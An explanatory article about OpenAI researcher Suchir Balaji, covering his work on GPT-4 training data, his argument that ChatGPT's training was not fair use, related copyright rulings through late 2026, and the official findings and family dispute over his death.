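# The Washington Post's coverage of OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji

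## Suchir Balaji's work at OpenAI and his part in the copyright lawsuits

Suchir Balaji was an AI researcher who spent nearly four years at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, before leaving in August 2024. That October, he publicly argued that OpenAI had broken copyright law by training its models on other people's work without permission. On 26 November, police found him dead in his San Francisco apartment. He was 26. The city's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, a finding his parents dispute.

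Eight days before police found Balaji dead, lawyers for The New York Times named him in their copyright suit against OpenAI as someone who might have relevant documents. That timing explains much of the attention, and some later accounts exaggerated his role.

Newspapers other than The Washington Post broke the two main stories about Balaji. The New York Times published his criticism of OpenAI on 23 October 2024. Fortune (2024) noted that the San Jose Mercury News was first to report his death, on a Friday evening in mid-December. Both papers were suing OpenAI at the time, according to the trade publication Legal Dive, so they had a stake in the subject, though that is not evidence that either got the facts wrong.

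### His work at OpenAI

Balaji first came to OpenAI as a summer intern in 2018, while studying computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI whistleblower found dead at home aged 26* (O'Brien, 2024). He had already worked as a software engineer at the online forum Quora, and in 2019 he interned at the startup Scale AI. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman then recruited him to a full-time job, according to *An OpenAI whistleblower was found dead in his apartment* (Garfinkle and Schwartz, 2025).

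One of his first projects there was WebGPT, a research system that searched the web to answer questions and helped lead to ChatGPT. After Balaji's death, Schulman wrote that the project "wouldn't have succeeded without him" and praised his eye for subtle bugs and logical errors. Balaji later did the work most relevant to the lawsuits, gathering and organising the enormous collections of online writing and other media used to train GPT-4, the fourth generation of OpenAI's main language model.

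Such a collection is called training data. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains in general terms how training works. A neural network is a mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, so the network's output is meaningless at first. Developers repeatedly show the network examples, measure how well it does, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the score. For a language model, the examples are passages of text and the basic task is to predict what comes next. Developers want the model to learn patterns that carry over to new text, not merely memorise the passages it has seen.

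A developer must copy text onto its own machines before the model can produce anything. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, pointed out that the copyright suits mostly target this initial copying. A finished model is not thought to contain whole copies of the works, and it seldom outputs anything close to one.

### Why he left, and what he told The New York Times

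Balaji told The New York Times that he left OpenAI because he had come to believe that its use of copyrighted data was illegal and that chatbots such as ChatGPT did society more harm than good. "If you believe what I believe, you have to just leave the company," he said, a remark that Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI Staffer Says the Company Is Breaking Copyright Law* also quotes.

Balaji told the Associated Press that he had gradually grown disillusioned with OpenAI, especially after its board fired and then rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. He disliked how the company was releasing its products, given their tendency to produce false statements. The departure of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of his mentors, also pushed him toward leaving. Schulman recalled that Balaji disagreed with the company's belief that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI better than humans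 across the board, was close, and that he was interested in a doctorate and in less fashionable research. Friends told Garfinkle and Schwartz that he thought OpenAI cared too much about selling software and spent too little on research, but they did not remember him raising copyright.

Copyright was more than an afterthought for Balaji, although his friends' memories could suggest otherwise. O'Brien traces the concern to his work on the GPT-4 data and says it sharpened once newspapers and novelists began to sue. But Balaji himself said that copyright was one of a "bag of issues", and that he settled on it because it was "actually possible to do something about". Most likely, he had several grievances and went public with the one that had a legal remedy.

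In the interview he explained how his view of the data work had changed. "With a research project, you can, generally speaking, train on any data," he said, and OpenAI had seen its work as research. Once it was selling a product, he argued, its models threatened the livelihood of the people and businesses whose writing they were trained on. He called this "not a sustainable model for the internet ecosystem as a whole" and said that regulation was the only way out. The same day, he published an essay on his website arguing on legal and mathematical grounds that ChatGPT's training was not fair use. Later that month, he acknowledged to the Associated Press that his opinion was unpopular among AI researchers, who were used to taking data from the internet.

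OpenAI replied that it built its models with "publicly available data, in a manner protected by fair use and related principles". It called this principle fair to creators, necessary for innovators and critical for American competitiveness. The company denied that training on other people's work was illegal, but did not deny doing it. Publicly available data can still be protected by copyright, as a newspaper article on an open web page is.

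### Copyright and fair use

Copyright gives the author of a work, or whoever has acquired the author's rights, control over who may copy it. Fair use is the main exception in American law. Judges developed it in the nineteenth century and Congress wrote it into the Copyright Act of 1976, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Fair Use Index* explains. A court that has to decide whether some unlicensed copying was fair must consider four factors:

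1. Purpose and character of the use: courts are readier to excuse noncommercial uses, and "transformative" ones, which add something new for a different purpose and do not substitute for the original.
2. Nature of the copyrighted work: copying a factual work, such as a news item, is easier to defend than copying a novel or a song.
3. Amount used: the more of a work someone copies, the weaker the defence, although courts have sometimes excused the copying of an entire work.
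4. Effect on the market: the defence suffers if the use cuts into the sales or value of the original, or would do so if many people did the same.

Courts have no formula for applying these factors. They weigh them together on the facts of each case, which left much room for disagreement in 2024. Meyer noted that many copyright lawyers expected the AI companies' defence to succeed. Mason Kortz of Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic, whom Legal Dive quotes, joked that ten intellectual property lawyers in a room would produce eleven opinions. Balaji's complaint, that OpenAI trained on people's data and then competed with them, mainly concerns the fourth factor. He had in mind the harm of market substitution, in which a new product replaces the original in its market.

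### The New York Times lawsuit in late 2024

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had used millions of its articles to train models that then competed with the newspaper. By autumn 2024 the case was in discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence. Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang (2024), in *Order*, added a suit by the Center for Investigative Reporting to the Times's case, which already included one by the Daily News and other newspapers. The interim deadline for gathering facts was 20 December.

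In a joint letter to the court on 1 November, The New York Times, Daily News and OpenAI disagreed over who should work out which articles OpenAI had used. The newspapers said their lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days searching the training data on a system OpenAI controlled. They said they had found millions of their works but had suffered repeated breakdowns and were "nowhere near done". They wanted an order making OpenAI identify and admit which of their works it had used for each family of models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4o. OpenAI answered that the data came to several hundred terabytes, that it could not easily pick out particular articles, and that the newspapers' consultants had apparently caused the breakdowns with malformed searches. It also objected that the newspapers had served separate requests for nearly 20 million works, or almost 500 million requests in all.

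Plaintiffs in this position would understandably take an interest in a former employee who had helped organise the data for GPT-4. The litigation continued after his death, and OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* lists court filings as late as October 2026.

### The filing of 18 November 2024

On 18 November the Times asked Wang to approve four more OpenAI custodians, including Balaji. It had earlier proposed eight other current or former employees, among them Sutskever and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap. According to Legal Dive, the paper's lawyers argued that Balaji would have "unique and relevant documents" supporting their allegations of wilful infringement. Infringement is wilful if the infringer knew that the copying was unlawful or recklessly ignored that possibility, and a finding of wilfulness can raise damages considerably. OpenAI's internal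 communications about the data therefore mattered. In the joint letter, OpenAI cited an earlier Times request for communications about "concerns over or legal implications of" using copyrighted material.

Business Insider's *OpenAI's lawyer says there are too many files from Ilya Sutskever* (2024) describes a custodian as a person whom the parties think has relevant evidence to produce before trial. Lawyers search the person's emails and files for agreed terms, review the results, and pass the relevant documents to the other side. Large cases have many custodians. In the parallel suit by the Authors Guild, an organisation of writers, OpenAI had accepted 24 and was resisting another eight. It told the court that those eight would add more than 886,000 documents, and estimated a 71 per cent duplication rate between their files and those of the custodians it had already accepted. To answer an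 objection of this kind, the Times needed to say that Balaji's documents were "unique" as well as relevant.

A custodian may never appear in court, or even hand over very much. According to *Opinion & Order Re* (Wang, 2025), a later ruling on text messages in the same litigation, lawyers for the Daily News interviewed 19 custodians for about an hour each. They decided not to collect one man's work texts because he used them only for matters such as telling colleagues he was on holiday. Wang saw nothing improper in this.

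Balaji had not testified at trial or in a deposition, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. He told the Associated Press that he would "try to testify" in the strongest copyright cases, and he considered the Times's suit the "most serious". Lawyers in a separate case brought by the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors had also sought his records. Neither O'Brien nor Legal Dive reported a ruling on the request to make him a custodian.

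Garfinkle and Schwartz went further, writing that the Times had named him "as a witness". The language quoted from the filing does not support this, because it only proposes him as a custodian. He had separately said that he wanted to testify. It is uncertain how much his testimony would have added. Bradley Hulbert, an intellectual property lawyer whom the same article quotes, thought the Times would probably have used it "for color" in front of a jury. His death ended any prospect of that testimony, but his documents may still have been available, since OpenAI would still have had any of his work files it had kept.

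### Whether he was a whistleblower

Most headlines about Balaji call him a whistleblower, meaning someone who uses inside knowledge to report suspected wrongdoing at an organisation. There is a fair case for the word, since he accused his former employer of breaking the law, did so under his own name, and had handled the data in question. Meyer observed at the time that employees of AI companies rarely went public over copyright. The most significant earlier case was Ed Newton-Rex, who resigned from Stability AI in 2023 with a similar argument.

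Garfinkle and Schwartz call Balaji a whistleblower, but they report that some people object to the word because he disclosed nothing new. They contrast him with nine OpenAI insiders who had come forward a few months earlier, alleging recklessness and deteriorating safety practices. OpenAI already said openly that it trained on publicly available material. Balaji disagreed with the company about whether this was legal, and an outsider with the same technical skill could have written much of his essay.

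The label "whistleblower" also seems to have come late. Meyer and Gizmodo, both writing in the week of the interview, called him a former researcher, not a whistleblower. The word is prominent in coverage after his death, and it suggests to readers who know nothing else about him that he was holding secrets. He may have had documents that would have helped the plaintiffs, as their lawyers believed, but he had not made any public. "Whistleblower" therefore describes him well only in the loose sense of an insider who objects in public, rather than someone who reveals what an organisation has hidden.

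## His argument that training was not fair use, and what courts have said since

In *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?*, Balaji (2024) applied the four factors to one product, ChatGPT, and concluded that none of them seemed to favour OpenAI. He focused on the copying done for training, as most of the lawsuits do. He began with the fourth and first factors because they usually matter most, and left the third until last because it needed some mathematics.

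Judges have since accepted some arguments like his about market harm and rejected others. Only one federal appeals court has ruled on AI training, in a case about a legal search engine, so whether training chatbots is fair use remains an open question.

### Market harm

OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's training data, so Balaji could not measure the harm to any particular source. He looked instead for signs that ChatGPT was drawing people away from existing websites. His main evidence was *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, a study of Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Traffic there fell by about 12 per cent after ChatGPT's release. People also posted fewer questions per topic, and the questions came from older accounts on average, suggesting that newer members were leaving or no longer joining. The study found no similar decline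 on Reddit. Balaji's other example was Chegg, a homework-help company whose shares dropped 40 per cent after it reported that ChatGPT was hurting its growth.

These figures measure website activity and investors' expectations, not lost sales of copyrighted text. Balaji added that he was not claiming OpenAI had trained on either site. That leaves a gap in his argument, because ChatGPT might have taken visitors from Stack Overflow without copying it. A model trained only on programming manuals could answer many of the same questions. So there is good evidence that ChatGPT competes with such sites, but much weaker evidence that the copying caused the loss.

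Balaji also argued that developers who trained without a licence deprived copyright owners of revenue, because a market for such licences existed. OpenAI and Google had signed deals for training data with Stack Overflow, Reddit, the Associated Press, News Corp and others. The standard objection is that this argument is circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law entitles the owner to charge it, and whether it does is the point in dispute. Balaji also found it unclear why companies would sign these deals if training were fair use. They might do so to avoid being sued, or to get more convenient access to the data.

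### Purpose of the use and nature of the works

Harm to a work's market does not always rule out fair use. A scathing review that quotes a book may hurt its sales, but the review is not a substitute for the book. Balaji traced this distinction from *Folsom v. Marsh*, an 1841 case about a biography of George Washington, to the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*. The Court held in *Warhol* that the first fair use factor is likely to weigh against a commercial use that shares the original's purpose, unless the copier has some other justification.

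Balaji asked whether the harm came from ChatGPT producing substitutes, rather than what the "purpose" of ChatGPT or of the whole internet was, which he thought was a hopeless question. He considered it "pretty obvious" that most of the harm came from substitutes. In his example, a programmer wants to know why a computer adds 0.1 and 0.2 and gets 0.30000000000000004. ChatGPT and Stack Overflow word their answers differently, but either one answers the programmer's question.

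The example also exposes a difficulty, because copyright covers only a particular way of writing the explanation of how computers store decimals, not the explanation itself. A programmer who learned the answer on Stack Overflow and then wrote a better tutorial would also take visitors from the site, and would do so lawfully. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* frames the issue in the pending cases more narrowly than Balaji did, as whether models substitute for works "by making accessible their protected expression".

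He spent little time on the second factor. Most material on the internet has some copyright protection, he wrote, so the factor was unlikely to help OpenAI much, and it tends to matter least anyway.

### The entropy estimate

Balaji saw two ways to read the third factor, the amount used. Developers train models on whole works, which counts against them, but the outputs almost never copy those works, which might count in the developers' favour. He argued that the second reading was less favourable to OpenAI than it looked, because copyright protects an author's creative choices and a model's output can draw on those choices without repeating the words. He used information theory to estimate how much the output draws on them.

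Entropy measures unpredictability in bits. A fair coin carries 1 bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time carries only about 0.47, because one can usually guess the result. English text is very predictable by this standard. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated its entropy at roughly 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character.

Let X be the training data and Y the model's outputs. H(X) and H(Y) are their entropies, and H(Y|X) is the unpredictability that remains in the outputs once the training data is fixed. The information that the two share, called mutual information, is

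I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Balaji divided this by H(X) to get what he called relative mutual information, or RMI. He could estimate H(Y|X) easily, since it is just the randomness of a trained model's output. H(X) was hard to estimate but not impossible. H(Y) was out of reach, because it would require averaging over every dataset on which someone might have trained the model. He therefore assumed that H(Y) is at least as large as H(X). A model that fits its data perfectly, or memorises it, has outputs as varied as the data, and a poorly fitted model may add noise. With that assumption,

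RMI ≥ 1 − H(Y|X) / H(X)

In the coin example, the data carries 1 bit of information per toss, as a fair coin does, and the trained model's output carries 0.47 bits. Under the formula, at least 53 per cent of the output's information comes from the data. The estimate rises as the output becomes more predictable.

Balaji illustrated this by further training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on some of Shakespeare's works. After one pass through the text, the model responded to the prompt "First Citizen:" with novel but incoherent lines. After five passes it mixed memorised and new material, and after ten it reproduced the opening of *Coriolanus*.

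For a handful of ChatGPT answers, he estimated that 73 to 94 per cent of the output corresponded to information in the training data. He attributed the answers' low entropy mainly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers adjust a model toward answers that people rate highly. They do this partly to reduce false statements, which random sampling can cause.

### Problems with the estimate, and what survives them

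The percentages depend on the assumed entropy of English. Balaji used 0.95 bits per character in the Shakespeare example. If he used the same value for ChatGPT, his lowest estimate, 73 per cent, would fall to about 57 per cent with the lowest entropy in Shannon's range and rise to about 80 per cent with the highest. Even 57 per cent is a lot, so the assumed entropy is not the main weakness.

The assumption about H(Y) is more serious. If a developer set every model to produce heads 90 per cent of the time, whatever its training data, the output would still carry 0.47 bits and the formula would still give 53 per cent, even though the data had contributed nothing. The formula fails in this case because H(Y) is smaller than H(X). Human feedback may have a similar effect on ChatGPT by pushing it toward a narrow style that its raters like. Balaji acknowledged that this could make his figures too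 high.

Even a correct figure would not identify whose work the model had used. Most people writing in English would follow "the United States of" with "America", and a model learns to do so from countless documents. Low entropy in such a passage reflects the regularity of the language or a widely known fact. Balaji inferred from the near-deterministic wording of ChatGPT's jokes that it had memorised them all. That is plausible, but a joke that appears on hundreds of websites may belong to nobody in particular. Entropy also gives no special weight to the choices that copyright protects, so a choice between two dates counts in the same way as a choice between two metaphors.

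Balaji's method also does not match the legal test, which concerns how much of the original was taken. He worked in bits per character, so length does not affect his results. If a model repeated one memorised sentence from a long novel, his method would score the output at or near 100 per cent, although the sentence is a tiny part of the novel. His figures are better read as rough estimates of how much of an answer comes from the training data as a whole.

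Legal scholars disagree about whether copyright protects what models learn in training. Sag (2024), in *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI*, argues that training is generally a "non-expressive use", and so probably fair, provided the model does not pass the original expression on to new audiences. On that view, anyone may use most of the information Balaji measured. Charlesworth (2025), in *Generative AI’s Illusory Case for Fair Use*, disputes the claim that models learn only uncopyrightable information.

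Balaji called his percentages "a pretty rough analysis" and said exact measurement was an open research question. His argument required only that the amount be more than trivial, so that the third factor would not clearly support OpenAI. His simpler point, that developers copy entire works to train models, does not depend on entropy. Memorisation can also be a legal problem. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026), a Munich court found in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that song lyrics were "reproducibly included in the models", because prompts could bring them out. That ruling applied German law to specific lyrics and does not support a general figure such as 73 per cent.

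### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first American ruling came in February 2025. Ross Intelligence, a startup, had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each pairing a question with several passages. The contractor based many of the questions on headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. Headnotes are short summaries of the points of law in a case. Judge Stephanos Bibas held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use.

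Bibas decided the first and fourth factors for Thomson Reuters and the other two for Ross, and called the fourth the most important. Ross had taken the headnotes to build a competing research tool. The finding closest to Balaji's licensing argument is that Ross had impaired Thomson Reuters' market for legal AI training data (Sag, 2025, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*).

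The Third Circuit affirmed on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the material for a very similar purpose. It had advertised itself against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to Ross. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the court also took into account the developing market for headnotes as training data, even though Thomson Reuters had not licensed them to others for that use.

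This is the strongest judicial support for the kind of licensing argument Balaji made, but it may not apply to ChatGPT. The court stressed that Ross's system generated no new text. Before the ruling, Jahner (2026) observed in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross also competed more directly with its source than the big AI developers do with theirs. Reactions to the decision were split. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use.

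### Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta

In the same week of June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in cases about companies that had copied books to train language models. Both judges found that the training was fair use on the evidence before them, but for quite different reasons.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup relied mainly on the first factor. He called the technology "among the most transformative" that people alive today would see, and held that training on the books was fair use. He treated Anthropic's central library of pirated books separately and refused to excuse it. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion, so no appeals court will review his reasoning in that case. Copyhype's *Not that kind of transformation* (2025) objects that Alsup used "transformative" in its everyday sense. It argues that in copyright law, a transformative use has to relate back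 to the original work, as a review or parody does. Balaji made a similar point when he contrasted ChatGPT with a book critic.

Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* on the fourth factor. He agreed that the training was transformative but did not treat that as decisive. He reasoned that a model can flood the market with works that compete with those it learned from, so he expected training without permission to be unlawful "in most cases". Meta won because the authors had barely raised this theory, known as market dilution, and had offered no meaningful evidence for it (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). Chhabria's remarks on dilution were not necessary to the result and do not bind other courts. He also left open a claim that Meta had distributed pirated books to other people while downloading them.

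Balaji's account of substitution is close to Chhabria's, since both were concerned with outputs that replace human work without copying anyone's sentences. Alsup rejected that theory, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing books. Balaji had also offered the kind of evidence that Chhabria found missing, a fall in traffic, though for websites rather than books. A court would want more than that, but Chhabria's opinion suggests that such evidence could matter.

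The licensing argument was less successful in California than in *Ross*. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for training licences as market harm, Chhabria because he found the argument circular. All three trial judges found that the third factor favoured the developer for the training copies, contrary to Balaji's reading.

The U.S. Copyright Office had taken a middle position a month before the California rulings. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, its report found that some training may qualify as fair use and some may not. The Office took both dilution and lost licensing income seriously as forms of harm, so its view of the fourth factor was closer to Balaji's than Alsup's was. Courts are not bound by the Office's view.

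### The New York Times v. OpenAI in late 2026

The case in which Balaji might have testified now depends on fair use, the question he wrote about. Judge Sidney Stein, in New York, has to decide whether to grant summary judgment on it, meaning a ruling without a trial. At the start of November, Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the news publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works and that the motions were still pending.

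In early September, the Justice Department sided with the AI companies, telling Stein in a filing that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The news organisations filed their opposition on 23 October. A week later OpenAI published excerpts from 20 supporting briefs and accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". Rijo notes that the selection included nothing from the publishers' supporters. Stein accepted a total of 56 outside briefs on 6 November, according to a Tech Policy Press list cited in Hetzscholdt's *Claude checks ChatGPT’s review of 56 amicus briefs* (2026).

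The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, filed a submission supporting neither side. It argued that training the models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably was not. Balaji did not separate the two in his essay. His best evidence was that sites lost visitors when ChatGPT began answering the questions people had brought to them. That evidence concerns ChatGPT's answers, and a court could find that they cause harm but still rule that the training was fair use.

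The parties' last briefs were due on 6 November. The schedule set no hearing date, and Stein appears not to have ruled by the beginning of December. Another judge may rule on fair use first, in *Concord v. Anthropic*, where music publishers are suing over the lyrics to 499 songs. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reported that she seemed open to Anthropic's fair use defence at a hearing on 21 October. Nine days later she called the company's arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Plaintiffs are still filing new suits, and Harfield (2026) counted eight in November in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*.

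## His death, the official findings and his family's challenge

San Francisco's police and medical examiner concluded that Balaji died by suicide, alone in his apartment. His parents, Poornima Ramarao and Balaji Ramamurthy, believe someone killed him. The authorities found no evidence of homicide, but they published little of their reasoning for eleven weeks, while the claim of murder spread widely.

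### The welfare check and the first reports

Balaji spent his 26th birthday, 21 November 2024, on a backpacking trip with friends off the coast of Los Angeles. He came home the next day and was briefly in touch with both parents, who then heard nothing more. Garfinkle and Schwartz report that Ramarao knocked on his door on 25 November and got no answer. She reported him missing the following day.

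That afternoon police officers, paramedics and the building manager entered the apartment for a welfare check and found him dead. The official date of death, 26 November, is the day paramedics pronounced him dead, but he may have died earlier.

According to the parents' later lawsuit, a representative of the medical examiner told Ramarao about 40 minutes afterwards that her son had died by suicide. She told the public broadcaster KQED that when she called the next morning, the police and the medical examiner each said the other was investigating. She asked the leasing office not to clean the apartment.

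Balaji's death became public in mid-December. The medical examiner's office told CNBC that it was a suicide, and the police said they had found no evidence of foul play, as Fortune reported at the time. OpenAI said it was "devastated", had offered the family its support, and respected the right of Balaji and others to share views freely.

### The private autopsy and the records lawsuit

Balaji's parents hired a forensic pathologist, who performed a second autopsy in December. They said the results pointed to murder but did not release them. A lawyer representing them at the time said he would not describe the autopsy as conclusive proof of murder.

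Most of what is known about the pathologist's findings comes from the parents' lawsuit. According to the lawsuit, the pathologist considered the bullet's path "atypical and uncommon" in suicides and noted a bruise. The medical examiner reported no other injuries. Kevin Rooney, a former prosecutor who also represented the family, told NewsNation in *Family of dead AI whistleblower Suchir Balaji speaks out* that he did not believe the death was a suicide, but conceded that suicide was "not impossible".

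A second expert, Dinesh Rao, worked from photographs Ramarao had sent him and never visited the apartment. In his report, he listed what he saw as anomalies at the scene and asked whether police had taken fingerprints.

On 31 January 2025 the parents sued for the city's records. According to KTVU's *Parents of OpenAI whistleblower sue San Francisco over son's unexpected death*, they sued under the California Public Records Act and alleged that officials had unfairly refused their requests. Rooney complained to KQED that the city had first said the investigation was closed but released no report, then said it could not release one because the investigation was open. The police told Garfinkle and Schwartz that the investigation had been open from the start.

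Balaji's parents sued the city for documents, and a judge could have ordered it to hand over every page without deciding how Balaji died. NewsNation, however, describes the suit as disputing the suicide finding.

### The findings of 14 February 2025

Two weeks later, the city answered the suit with the medical examiner's 13-page report and a four-page letter from the police and the medical examiner. Both agencies stood by the ruling of suicide, and the police closed the case (Schwartz and Garfinkle, 2025, *San Francisco police officially rule OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji’s death a suicide*).

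Much of the evidence concerns whether anyone else could have entered the apartment. The San Francisco Office of the Chief Medical Examiner's *Cause and Manner of Death Report* (2025) describes a fourth-floor apartment with one entrance, which officers found deadbolted. The windows had devices that stopped them opening more than about four inches. Investigators saw no forced entry and no disturbance inside, and they found a key to the apartment there, which makes it less likely that someone else locked the door on the way out. Security cameras and the building's electronic key fob records showed nobody else entering during the relevant period, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Whistleblower’s Death Ruled a Suicide by Autopsy Report* (2025).

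Balaji had bought and registered the gun in January 2024, and forensic tests matched it to the shot that killed him.

The medical examiner found no evidence for any cause or manner of death other than suicide. The police wrote that there was "insufficient evidence" to find a homicide, which is a weaker statement on its own. But the police chief, Bill Scott, also wrote that the facts together supported the conclusion that Balaji was alone. The locked door, the cameras and the fob records are separate kinds of evidence, so a mistake about one would not invalidate the others.

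### The family's objections

Ramamurthy told KQED that someone might have got into the complex through any of several entrances. An intruder would also have had to enter and leave the apartment, whose only door was bolted when police arrived.

The day after the findings came out, Ramarao wrote on X that police had never retrieved camera footage from the leasing office, in a post reproduced in The Week's *How did Suchir Balaji die* (2025). But the official account is that investigators did review footage, and the parents' own lawsuit says police told their lawyers that detectives had briefly reopened the case to look at the building's recordings. Ramarao may have meant different recordings.

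Ramarao has said that the private autopsy showed someone shot her son from behind, according to Futurism. The medical examiner found otherwise, and so did the parents' own pathologist, according to their lawsuit. Ramarao also told KQED that the apartment showed signs of a struggle, but the medical examiner recorded no disturbance there.

Balaji's parents believe he bought the gun for protection around the time he left OpenAI. According to the medical examiner's record, he bought it about seven months before he left and more than nine months before he publicly criticised the company. One friend told Garfinkle and Schwartz that the purchase had not seemed unusual, since others in their circle owned guns for recreation and self-defence.

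The family's strongest argument is about the thoroughness of the investigation. The medical examiner carried out a partial autopsy with a CT scan, not a full one. The published report also gives two different numbers for Balaji's apartment, a careless mistake in a document meant to settle doubts, although it has no bearing on the locked door or the gun. The lawsuit also alleges that no officer or examiner asked Ramarao about her son. However, the report records her account of his job and their last messages, so someone took information from her at some point.

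His parents also point to the absence of a note. Most people who die by suicide do not leave one (Lichtenberg and Roytburg, 2025, *Elon Musk escalates feud with Sam Altman by reviving baseless conspiracy theory*), so its absence is weak evidence either way.

In January 2026 The San Francisco Standard compared the family's privately commissioned reports with police body-camera footage and the building's records. It concluded that the records did not support many of the family's key claims, according to Hoodline's *New Evidence Rattles OpenAI Whistleblower Death Story In San Francisco* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the investigation. The Standard also found no indication that anyone else had entered the apartment.

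Futurism reports that Balaji's parents dismissed a lawyer whom Ramarao accused of "changing the narrative", and that she came to distrust the pathologist they hired, whose autopsy she cites.

### How the claim of murder spread

On 29 December 2024 Ramarao wrote on X that her son had been murdered and called for an FBI investigation. The post received nearly 3 million views, and Elon Musk, who owns the platform, replied, "This doesn't seem like a suicide." By then the medical examiner had ruled the death a suicide but had published none of the evidence.

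In mid-January the former Fox News host Tucker Carlson interviewed Ramarao on his podcast, under a caption calling Balaji "likely murdered". Musk then shared with his 213 million followers a post stating as fact that Balaji had been murdered, according to The Star's *OpenAI whistleblower’s death fuels ‘conspiracy theory’ boosted by Elon Musk, Tucker Carlson*. Other users accused OpenAI. The police had found no evidence of foul play, and their final findings a month later did not change that.

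Two academics quoted in the same article suggested why this happened so quickly. Subramaniam Vincent, director of journalism and media ethics at a Santa Clara University centre, said that people become suspicious when someone they regard as a whistleblower dies suddenly while apparently about to reveal more. The authorities' silence after their first statement gave the family further cause for concern. Nolan Higdon, who studies online culture and propaganda, called the theory "baseless" and pointed to the extra money influencers and podcasters can earn from posts and shows that draw a large audience.

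Carlson raised the death again when he interviewed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 10 September 2025. He cited Ramarao's claims of a struggle and cut camera wires, and told Altman that Balaji was "definitely murdered, I think". The city had already published findings that the apartment was undisturbed and that the cameras showed nobody else entering. Altman said he had spent a lot of time reading about the case and that "it looks like a suicide to me". He called the death a tragedy and remarked that he had not done many interviews in which he was accused of murder.

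Hours later Musk posted "He was murdered", which directly contradicted the official findings. Lichtenberg and Roytburg give no new evidence behind the statement.

Musk was also in a long dispute with OpenAI. He helped found the company, left it in 2018 and later started a competitor. By January 2025 he had sued it twice over its move from non-profit to for-profit, and had dropped one of the suits. He may have been sincere about Balaji, but he had an interest in damaging OpenAI's reputation, and his posts should not be treated as evidence about the death.

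### Calls for openness

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, called in January 2025 for a "full and transparent investigation" by the FBI or another appropriate agency. He was responding to what he called the family's "very serious concerns about foul play", but he did not say that anyone had killed Balaji. After a long call with Ramarao, he believed there were "unanswered questions" and said he would leave the matter to federal law enforcement, according to American Kahani's *Congressman Ro Khanna Wants FBI to Do Full and Transparent Investigation*. The FBI would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

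In February 2025, two of Balaji's friends told Garfinkle and Schwartz that they had no opinion about what had happened but wanted a more thorough investigation. One said the police had never called. OpenAI said it had offered the San Francisco police its help, and that law enforcement were "the right authorities" to give updates.

The complaint about secrecy had some substance. The medical examiner's office had said it would release its final report once laboratory tests were complete. The laboratory dated its report 24 December 2024, but the office published nothing more until 14 February, after the parents had sued. The office may have needed time to review the case, and investigators often have good reason to withhold details. Rooney accepted this, but argued that investigators should at least have told the family in general terms what they were doing. Ramarao called the delay a sign of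 a cover-up. The documents the city eventually released supported its original finding, so the delay suggests poor communication more than concealment.

### The parents' campaign in 2026

In May 2026, Frances Wang reported for the television station KGO that challenging the suicide ruling had become full-time work for Balaji's parents (*Parents of OpenAI whistleblower intensify dispute over suicide ruling*). They had hired a former FBI agent as a private investigator. They also said that new findings, some of them about ballistics, had emerged that month, but Wang gives no details that could be checked against the official tests.

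Ramarao said that her first aim was to prove a homicide. The couple's more modest immediate goal was to have the ruling changed from suicide to "undetermined", meaning that the evidence did not settle how he died. They would not have to identify a killer for that, but they would still have to cast serious doubt on the evidence that he was alone. The ruling was still suicide when Wang wrote, and officials do not appear to have changed it since.

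The parents had also attended the Oakland trial between Musk and OpenAI, partly to support Musk and partly to draw attention to their son's case. Reports that they have sued his landlord are harder to confirm. Wang mentions no such suit, and KQED and KTVU describe a different one, against the city over its records.

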